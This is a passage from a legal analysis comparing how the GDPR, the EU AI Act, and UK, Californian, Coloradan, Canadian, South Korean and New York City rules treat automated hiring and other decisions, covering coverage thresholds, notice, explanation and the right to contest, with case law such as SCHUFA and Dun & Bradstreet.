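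An assessment from October 2023 gave an immigration tool 52 for risk and 35 for mitigation (IRCC, 2023). On the current scale, the mitigation score is 47% of the maximum of 75, so there is no deduction, and the risk score is 31% of the maximum of 169, which is Level II. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but the level was the same. Better safeguards would not have changed the level, since a 15% deduction would have lowered the risk score to 44.2, or 26%, which is still Level II. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool for managing the workload on Employment Insurance files scored 30, or 18% on the current scale, and was assigned to Level I.

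The argument for putting the visa system at Level II is that its only direct effect on an applicant is to help her, by approving her eligibility. But the system also sorts applications, which determines who gets the quicker route. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, told a parliamentary committee that the department had trained the technology on officers' past decisions, which may reflect racial bias. If officers used to be unduly suspicious of applicants from Senegal, the software might learn to treat fewer of them as routine. An applicant who waited longer as a result would probably not know why.

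Level II is for decisions whose effects are moderate and probably reversible, as they are for most tourists. But for a woman applying to come to Montreal for her father's funeral, a two-week delay could be as bad as a refusal, and she could not undo it by applying again. The assessment gives one level to the whole system, so her application gets the same safeguards as a tourist's.

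## Which decisions and effects bring a person within the law

Canada's directive covers the woman in Dakar even though an officer decides her application, because software sorted it beforehand. That would not be enough under most other laws, which require that D belong to the protected class, that the software play a large enough part in the decision, and that the decision affect D seriously enough. A data subject or consumer can meet the first condition but fail either of the others, for instance because a recruiter studied the CV before rejecting it.

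### How much the software must contribute

Article 22 of the GDPR sets the strictest test. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), take "solely" to mean that no person was meaningfully involved. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the result, so an employer cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk without that authority approve every score.

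The technology need not be AI. Covington gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

South Korea's guidelines, which count only fully automated hiring as high-impact, set a similar limit for that one use.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, a company must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The UK definition covers roughly the same decisions as the EU rule, but EU law leaves these details to guidelines and courts. More importantly, UK companies may now make most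 such decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided they offer safeguards. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025, which excluded most software that only advises.

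Colorado's act covers software that advises. The law firm Baker Botts explains that, under the act's definition, output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. Ranking, scoring and recommending can all qualify, however carefully a person reviewed the result.

The act's exemption for tools that only prepare information for human review makes the boundary less clear. Suppose a tool reduces each CV to three lines and leaves out D's five years of management experience. A recruiter who reads only the summary may reject D because of the omission. An employer would say the tool only prepared information, while D could answer that nobody reviewed what it had left out. If the tool had also added a score, the act would probably cover it.

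Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Recital 171 refers more narrowly to decisions based "mainly" on the output. If courts follow the recital, Article 86 will not cover a hiring decision in which the recruiter gave the system's score and an interview equal weight, and it will be narrower than Colorado's test. Without the recital, the two tests seem equally broad.

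AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, supports the broader reading. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which suggests that the role can range from advising to deciding. The point remains open, however, because "on the basis of" is vague enough that a court could use the recital to interpret it, even though a recital cannot override an article.

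Canada's test is the loosest. Its directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including in an assessment that feeds into the decision, so a system that only sorts the application from Dakar is covered.

A strict test gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. That may help D if the person really reviews the application, but a nominal reviewer costs little, and D cannot tell the difference. A loose test removes this incentive, but it treats a careful employer that uses a score as a second opinion much like one that lets the score decide. It also leads to more notices, many of them about software that did not affect the decision.

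### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling shows that a case can fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the decision. A bank in Germany refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA had used statistical methods and facts about OQ to estimate how likely OQ was to repay.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the personal data it held and to remove data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which information it had used or how it had weighted it. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse did not take the matter further, so OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice, which gave its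 judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), on 7 December 2023.

The bank had refused OQ without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied having decided anything. If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 or the access rules linked to it. The bank would have had little to explain and could have pointed to the employee who signed the refusal.

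The Court considered three conditions: whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, explains, the dispute was about the word "decision", since nobody contested that software had produced the score or that refusing credit was serious enough.

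The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court held the word broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected OQ much as the refusal did. The Court also warned that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that such treatment would risk "circumventing" Article 22. They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

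As Verfassungsblog notes, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use scores. A lender that weighs the score against payslips and an interview may not draw strongly on it. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but not when it sends it to another, and SCHUFA may have to ask its customers how they use it. Article 22 also permits automated decisions that a law authorises, and according to the law firm Michalsons, the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

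For D, the ruling matters most if A scores candidates itself and sells the results to many employers. A would then be in SCHUFA's position and could owe D duties under the GDPR, even though C made the hiring decision and sent the rejection.

The law is less certain if C runs the software on its own computers. With no outside agency involved, C holds both the score and the decision, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. AlgoSoc nevertheless reads the ruling as covering any fully automated part of a decision that plays a determining role. This is the better reading, because otherwise an employer that scored applicants in-house would escape a rule that binds an agency doing the same work.

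Even on the broader reading, many mixed decisions remain outside Article 22. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose algorithm picks out people suspected of fraud for officials to investigate. If the officials make their own inquiries, they do not draw strongly on the algorithm in deciding whether fraud took place. The people it picked out still face an investigation that others do not. They could argue that the selection was itself a decision with a significant effect, a question the ruling does not settle.

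### The proposal to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2025) presents the changes as technical and as preserving the existing standard of protection. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new version would instead state that companies may make such decisions if they meet one of the same three conditions.

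The conditions would look much the same, but courts could treat doubtful cases differently. In SCHUFA the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, but they might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects to the proposal because it would end the present structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

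The Commission also wanted to relax the exception for contracts. At present, a company will struggle to show that automation was "necessary" if a person could easily have made the decision. Data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. Under the proposal, it would not matter that a person could have made the decision, so an employer with 40 applications could rely on the exception too. The word "necessary" would then seem to exclude little.

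The member states accepted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note dated 17 April, says that the compromise text keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions, as several governments had asked. A recital would still say that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to decide. The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. This condition covers only the choice between automated methods, so it would not require C to consider whether a recruiter could make the decision instead.

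EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with Parliament cannot start until Parliament agrees on its own position, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft on 25 June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EDRi reported over the summer that the joint draft did not yet cover every issue, partly because the political groups disagreed. The current Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new one.

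### How serious the effect must be

The next table compares the effects that each law requires.

| Law | Effect required | Must it be adverse? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal effects, or effects that are similarly significant | No |
| UK | The same | No |
| California | Provision or denial of lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or health care | No |
| Colorado | Access, eligibility, selection or pay in seven areas of life, or terms that seriously restrict access | No, though some rights arise only after an adverse decision |
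| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Legal or similarly significant effects, through a listed high-risk use | Yes, in the person's own view |
| South Korea | Significant effects on, or risks to, life, physical safety or fundamental rights, in listed fields | No |
| Canada | Any effect on legal rights, privileges or interests | No |

The GDPR and UK tests are open-ended. A legal effect is a change in someone's status, entitlements or contractual rights. The Covington lawyers give online credit applications and automated recruitment as likely examples of similarly significant effects. D's rejection therefore counts, and so would an automatic decision to hire D.

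A list makes the law easier to apply, but it leaves out whatever the legislators did not think of or did not want to regulate. Suppose an insurer's software rejects a woman's application for car insurance. California's list does not mention insurance. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers life and health insurance but not car insurance, so if she lives in France she has no right under Article 86. Article 22 of the GDPR could still protect her there, because she may lose a job without a car. Colorado's list includes insurance, but its law exempts insurers that are subject to the state's separate law on their algorithms.

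A Bulgarian case, *Yettel Bulgaria*, raises the same difficulty. A customer disputed software-generated mobile phone invoices, and the national court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles consumers to an intelligible explanation of the invoicing algorithm. The wording suggests it does not, since Annex III does not mention phone bills.

Colorado's test covers more than refusals. The law firm ZwillGen divides it into two parts. The first covers access to an opportunity or service, eligibility or selection for it, and compensation. The second covers prices and other important terms that are reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter access. If a landlord's software accepts a family but requires six months' rent in advance, the family could argue that the landlord has effectively refused them. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated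 Decision-Making Technology*, mentions only access, eligibility and compensation, so people who read only the summary could miss such cases. The act also excludes what Baker Botts describes as "low-stakes or routine decisions", and landlords and employers will probably test the limits of that exclusion.

Canada sets no minimum level of seriousness for decisions that affect rights, privileges or interests. Its four impact levels determine how much the department must do. A client who is only slightly affected therefore gets light safeguards, whereas a law with a minimum would give her none.

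Of these rules, only Article 86 refers to the person's own opinion. The person must believe that the decision has adversely affected their health, safety or fundamental rights. D does not have to prove that C discriminated, only to believe that the rejection harmed a fundamental right, such as the right to equal treatment or the freedom to choose an occupation.

A person who believes a decision harmed them needs the explanation to find out whether they are right, so requiring proof of harm beforehand would make the right to an explanation almost useless. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, which a court can judge for itself, and the system must be high-risk. These conditions limit the right even though, as companies could object, anyone can claim to feel wronged. An applicant who believes that a slow reply violated her dignity, for example, would fail the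 first condition.

The reference to adverse impact seems mainly to exclude people who are content with the result, such as an applicant who got the job and is only curious about the score. AlgoSoc suggests that it is meant to spare deployers from explaining trivial systems, such as tools for indexing documents, but the requirement of a high-risk system already does that.

### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

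Annex III lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so A's software would normally be high-risk. But Article 6(3) contains an exception, often called the filter. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. As Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, explains, the system must also be intended for at least one of these:

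- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The provider makes this judgment itself, before anyone has used the system on D. If A decides that its software passes the filter, C will treat it as an ordinary tool and D will not get an explanation under Article 86.

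AlgoSoc warns that providers and deployers may use the exceptions to keep systems out of the high-risk class when they belong in it. The provider has a financial interest in avoiding high-risk status, which brings testing, documentation and oversight duties. The deployer also benefits, because it avoids its own duties. The affected person bears the consequences of a mistake but has no part in the assessment, and may never learn that it took place.

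Without a filter, a tool that renames files in a recruitment department could need the same paperwork as one that ranks candidates. A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration requirement, but the July 2026 amendment kept it and only reduced the information providers must submit. National authorities can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

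A's opinion does not bind a court either. Article 6(3) depends on whether the system actually poses a significant risk, so D could argue that A was wrong and that the right to an explanation existed all along. In practice this would be difficult, because D would need to know which product C used and prove that it poses a significant risk, when only A and C can inspect the software. Parliament's 2023 amendments would have provided a stronger check by requiring the provider to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object.

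The best argument against using the filter is the last paragraph of Article 6(3), under which a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A score that predicts how well D would do the job is profiling because it evaluates D automatically from personal data. A therefore cannot use the filter for this software, even if A considers the risk low.

The filter therefore poses a greater risk to people affected by less obvious tools. Suppose that a program copies details from CVs into a standard form and records D's employment as starting in 2024 instead of 2019. A recruiter reads the form and rejects D for lack of experience. The program did not evaluate anyone, so its maker can plausibly call this a narrow procedural task, even though the error led to D's rejection. D would have to use the GDPR to find and correct the mistake.

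The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems make evasion harder. According to Kowalski, they treat several AI systems as one if their combined output influences a decision about a person. So A could not split its scoring software into a reader, a sorter and a calculator and claim the exception for each. Under the drafts, human involvement also does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so adding a reviewer would not help A avoid that classification. The Commission expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

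It is also unclear when D's right to an explanation begins. The July amendment delayed the chapter containing Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but Article 86 is outside that chapter. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so D has no right to an explanation before then. D could answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The company's argument is probably stronger, because the right is hard to separate from the high-risk classification it depends on.

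### One applicant with a score of 62

Suppose that A's software gives D 62 points out of 100 and that C's cutoff is 70. C could reach the same rejection in four ways:

- Automatic: the software sends the rejection without anyone seeing the application.
- Quick look: a recruiter sees the score, spends 20 seconds on the file and confirms the rejection.
- Ranking: a recruiter receives 300 names in order, without scores or a cutoff, and reads the first 30 CVs. D is in 140th place, so nobody opens D's CV.
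- Full reading: a recruiter who can overrule the software studies D's CV for ten minutes with the score beside it, and then rejects D.

The table assumes that D belongs to the protected class, C owes duties under the law in question, and all the rules have taken effect. For Canada, it also assumes that C is a federal department.

| Law | Automatic | Quick look | Ranking | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
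| South Korea, ministry's guidelines | High-impact | Probably not high-impact | Probably not high-impact | Not high-impact |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| UK | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| California | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter understood the score |
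| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Canada | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Even in the automatic version, the Korean guidelines would give D no binding claim, because the operators owe their duties to C. The GDPR would cover an automatic rejection but not necessarily forbid it. C might be able to justify the rejection under the contract exception, but would then have to offer D the safeguards.

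None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so the outcome depends on what the recruiter did in the 20 seconds. If the job requires a nursing licence and D has none, 20 seconds is enough, and the recruiter has her own reason to reject D. If she saw only "62, below cutoff", she added nothing. C's past decisions would be good evidence. A recruiter who has confirmed 2,000 low scores in a row and never overruled one is in much the same position as OQ's bank, while one who overrules the software in a fifth of cases is clearly making decisions. In California, C would also have to show that the recruiter analysed the other relevant information, which she could hardly have done if she never opened the CV.

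The ranking is a harder case because the recruiter made real decisions, but only about the 30 people whose CVs she read. D lost out because the software ranked 139 people higher. C could say that the recruiter was free to read further down the list. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court would probably ask how often she did so, and whether anyone below 30th place had ever got an interview. If nobody had, the ranking determined the outcome of D's application as firmly as a cutoff would have.

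The laws differ most over the full reading. Colorado's act probably still applies, because the score need only have been more than a trivial factor. But the output must also have affected the outcome, so the recruiter could rebut this by showing that she would have rejected D anyway. Under Article 86, the answer depends on whether courts adopt the recital's word "mainly". Canada's directive applies because the score assisted her judgment, even if she disagreed with it.

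The two EU rights overlap in the first three versions. Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. Where Article 22 of the GDPR covers the rejection, D would mainly rely on the GDPR. Article 86 adds most when a person took a real part in the decision, or when the system used no personal data, as in AlgoSoc's example of a decision based on anonymised location data.

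D receives the same email in all four versions. C's records could show who opened the file, for how long and what they changed. The AI Act will require employers to keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. An applicant who asks later than that may find that nobody can establish which version took place.

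## Notice, explanation and the chance to contest

The email that rejects D need not mention software, so D's other rights are of little use without a notice.

### Who tells D about the software

The EU AI Act will require C to tell D. Article 26(11) covers any listed high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions about people, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the act. C must inform those people without waiting for them to ask. The duty applies regardless of the result or the weight of the score, so it extends to the person C hires and to a candidate who withdraws before C decides.

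The article does not specify when or how C must give this notice. According to a recital, the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decision involved and the right to an explanation. But C could probably satisfy the article itself with one sentence on the application form.

Employees get an earlier notice under Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, classes recruitment tools as high-risk. C's works council should therefore hear about A's software before any outside applicant does, and it could question C about it. D does not work for C, so D has no claim under Article 26(7).

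Both duties start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant in Paris depends on the GDPR. If C's software decides without meaningful human involvement, C must say so when it collects the CV, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If a recruiter takes a real part in each decision, C does not have to give D this information.

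California will require the fullest notice. From 1 January 2027, a business must give notice by the time it collects the personal information the software will use. The notice must state a specific purpose, the categories of information that affect the output, the kind of output and how the business uses it. It must also describe people's rights to opt out and to ask about the decision, though the business may withhold trade secrets. D would learn about the scoring while still deciding whether to apply.

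Under Colorado law, a company gives consumers a general notice that it uses a covered tool and sends details only to those who receive an adverse decision.

In Canada, the notice required depends on the system's impact level. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a department does not have to give notice at Level I. From Level II, it must give a plain-language notice in every channel it uses to deliver the service, such as its website or telephone line. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of how the system works and of its training data, along with the results of any audits. The woman in Dakar, whose visa application goes through a Level II system, should be able to find out about the software before she applies.

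South Korea's AI Basic Act requires notice only to users, so D gets none under that act.

### New York City's experience

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. It applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces their own judgment in hiring or promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses.

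Only candidates and employees who live in the city are entitled to the notice. If C has an office in Manhattan, an applicant who lives in Brooklyn is entitled to it but one who lives in Newark is not, although both can read the published audit. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so a woman who hasn't applied has no right to notice if the software finds her online profile and rejects it. Employers may post the notice on their website's careers page instead of sending it to individuals.

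In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have concluded that theirs falls outside the law, which employers initially judge for themselves. In either case, an outsider finds nothing on the website and cannot tell these employers from one that is ignoring its duties, a situation the paper's title calls "null compliance."

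Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the software selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. A ratio below four-fifths is a common US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. These results may reflect good software, but employers with worse results also had an incentive not to publish.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the department.

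The auditors' 17 cases are only potential violations, because a website rarely shows what software an employer uses. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since a regulator that relies on complaints will mostly miss employers that give no notice.

The EU and Colorado have a similar problem, since a company or its supplier decides whether a tool is covered before anyone notifies D. Applicants to public bodies in the EU have another way to find out, because public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database. D could look up a city council there, but private employers do not have to register.

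### What Article 86 gives D

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the right to an explanation, which the July 2026 amendment did not change. Its first paragraph sets these conditions:

| Words of Article 86(1) | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "subject to a decision" | D can ask, because C rejected D. Someone harmed by a decision about another person cannot. |
| "taken by the deployer" | C must answer. A, which built the software, owes D nothing under this article. |
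| "on the basis of the output" | The score must have counted towards the rejection, but it is unclear how much. |
| "listed in Annex III" | Hiring is on the list. A diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not. |
| "with the exception of systems listed under point 2" | Safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure do not count. |
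| "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" | The threshold is almost the same as in Article 22 of the GDPR. |
| "they consider to have an adverse impact" | D's own view of the harm is enough. |
| "the right to obtain" | D has to ask. The article sets no deadline and requires no particular form. |

Article 86's exclusion of critical infrastructure rarely matters, because a system that regulates water pressure seldom makes decisions about individuals. But an electricity company's safety software might disconnect a single house to protect the local network. If the woman who lives there relies on a dialysis machine, the decision could seriously harm her, yet the article would not entitle her to an explanation. She may still be entitled to one under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated and used data from her meter.

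Someone who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". C could explain the system's role by telling D that the software scored each CV out of 100, that a recruiter looked at every score below 70 and that she confirmed the rejection.

The main elements are harder to define. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads the article as not requiring an explanation of how the system produced its output. On that reading, C could answer that D's score was 62 and the cutoff was 70.

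That may be adequate if a recruiter studied the file and had her own reasons, because C can then give those reasons. If she only confirmed the score, D would learn nothing useful. In that case the factors behind the score are the main elements of the decision, because there were no others. Recital 171 supports this wider reading, since it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

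Article 86(2) allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to make exceptions. A member state might, for example, restrict explanations that would expose a police investigation.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only where the GDPR or another EU law does not already provide it. This may affect borrowers. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new consumer credit directive has entitled people to an explanation and a review of the decision when a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness. A borrower would use that directive first and need Article 86 only for anything it does not cover.

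### What a GDPR explanation must contain

The Court of Justice set the standard for GDPR explanations on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested she could not afford it. CK asked the agency for the logic behind the assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose it, and a federal court agreed that the agency had not told her enough.

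When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the city of Vienna decided she already had enough information. She took the city to court. The Vienna court noted that the information she had received suggested her credit was good, which contradicted the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice what a company must explain.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them to challenge a decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

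For D, such an explanation might be that two more years of experience would have raised the score from 62 to 71, or that a degree from another college would have. The second explanation would expose the pattern in earlier recruits' careers.

A weakness of this method is that C chooses which changes to report. If either change would have taken D above the cutoff, C could mention the experience and omit the college. D could object that C had not explained the principles it actually applied, but D would first have to suspect that something was missing.

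The Court also ruled out Austria's general exclusion, which denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. C therefore could not end the matter by telling D that A's weightings are confidential. The authority or court would see them, though D might not. Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention trade secrets, so it is less clear how C should handle them under that article.

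This right to an explanation is secure only where Article 22 covers the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's usefulness for this reason. *Dun & Bradstreet* strengthened the right for people who have it but did not extend it to D if a recruiter really made the choice.

### What C is able to explain

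C may not know why D scored 62. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how recruitment software could meet the AI Act. In the process they describe, the software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, measures how well it matches the job description and ranks the candidates, and recruiters make the final choice.

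How a tool matches CVs to jobs affects what anyone can explain about the score. Some tools compare weighted keywords, so C could see that D's CV lacked one. Others convert the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers and measure how close the two lists are, which captures meaning better but gives no simple reason for the score. Some ask a large language model for the score directly.

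If A rents that model from another company, A may lack the technical information it needs to show that its product complies. Punzi and colleagues warn that this gap makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system and ultimately affects the applicants. Article 86 thus puts the duty to explain on the last company in the chain, which probably understands the software least.

Records may not help much. Mahale notes that the act sets minimum contents for automatic logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Providers of hiring tools can largely choose what to record. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system in general. Only the logs, which are kept for a shorter time, might show what happened to D's application.

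C designed its own hiring procedure, so it can still describe the software's role without any of this, but it will have difficulty giving the reasons for the score. An employer that expects requests for reasons would do well to ask, before signing the contract, for software that can supply them.

### Explanations in Colorado, California and Canada

In Colorado, the company must describe the decision and the software's role within 30 days of a rejection, even if D doesn't ask. In California, D must make a request, and the business normally has 45 days to answer. It must give its purpose in using the software, information about the software's logic, the outcome for D and how it used the output to reach that outcome.

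Canada's explanations depend on the impact level. Under the 2023 text:

- At Level I, a department can explain common results in general terms, for instance on a page of frequently asked questions.
- At Level II, a client whom the department refuses a benefit or service can request an explanation.
- At Levels III and IV, the explanation must come with the refusal.

The same text gives the most detailed account of what an explanation should contain. Clients should learn the system's role, what data it used and where the data came from, the criteria it applied, its output and how to interpret it, and the main factors behind the decision. The explanation should also mention any way to challenge the result. If D applied to a federal department that used A's software, an explanation of only "62, below cutoff" would probably not be enough.

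An automatic explanation reaches people who would never have asked for one, but it costs more because the company has to prepare one for every rejected applicant. An employer that rejects thousands of people will probably send standard paragraphs, but it has a reason to look at an individual file when someone asks. New York's two complaints in two years suggest that few people use rights they have to discover for themselves, so it seems better to give a first explanation automatically and more detail on request.

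### Whether Article 86 already applies

If C rejects D this month, it is uncertain whether D can use Article 86. Under the original plan, the high-risk duties for hiring tools and the right to an explanation would have started together. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the expected start date for most of the remaining provisions, subject to changes in the planned amendment.

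The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the amended Article 113 delays the high-risk rules, including those that classify systems as high-risk. The amendment does not delay Article 86, which on a literal reading has applied since 2 August 2026.

The two published readings disagree on when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. Mahale treats the right as already in force and sees a gap of about sixteen months in which people can demand explanations before anyone has to keep the logs and documents that would support them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ties the practical reach of Article 86 to the high-risk timetable, which means 2 December 2027 for hiring.

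No official interpretation appears to settle the point. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and does not mention Article 86 in that explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's page on the article gives no separate start date.

The reason for the delay helps D. C needs no technical standard to say what part a score played in its own decision.

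But C has a strong reply under Article 111(2), as amended. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the delayed rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date. Deployers count as operators. Any software that C could have used on D this month was on the market before December 2027. D loses either way, because Article 111(2) seems to exempt C for now if the software already counts as high-risk, and Article 86 does not cover the software if it does not yet count as high-risk.

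D could argue that Article 111(2) is meant to spare companies from redesigning products they have already sold, not to let an employer refuse an explanation. A court that considered the act's purpose might agree. But the paragraph refers to the whole regulation and excludes only the prohibited practices from the grace period, so it is safer to assume the later date applies.

The exemption can also outlast 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. C could therefore buy A's software in 2029 and, on a literal reading, owe D neither a notice nor an explanation under the act. Vendors that regularly retrain or rebuild their software will struggle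 to keep this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Getting the decision changed

Article 86 doesn't require C to reconsider its decision. C can truthfully explain that it rejected D because of a gap in D's CV, learn from D that there was no gap, and still leave the rejection in place. The AI Act gives D no right to a human review, a correction or a new decision.

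An explanation may still help D to use another law. AlgoSoc suggests that asking a national court for a system's documentation and logs could be easier than arguing over whether Article 86 applies. But Article 86 lets a person approach the employer without starting legal proceedings, which suits someone who has not yet decided whether they have a case.

The GDPR lets people contest some decisions. If C relies on the contract or consent exception for a fully automated rejection, Article 22(3) entitles D to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this "a version of algorithmic due process". According to guidelines from the data protection authorities, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, including anything D adds. If a law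 authorises the automated decision, that law must provide the safeguards instead.

UK law keeps these safeguards and adds that companies must give people information about the decision.

D can also have inaccurate data corrected under the GDPR, whether or not the decision was automated. In Nowak's case, the Court of Justice observed that an exam candidate could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam. Similarly, D cannot insist that 62 should be 75. Correcting the data doesn't oblige C to run the software again unless D can also contest the decision.

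Colorado combines the two steps. After an adverse decision, D can correct factual errors and seek human review, even if a recruiter took part in the original decision.

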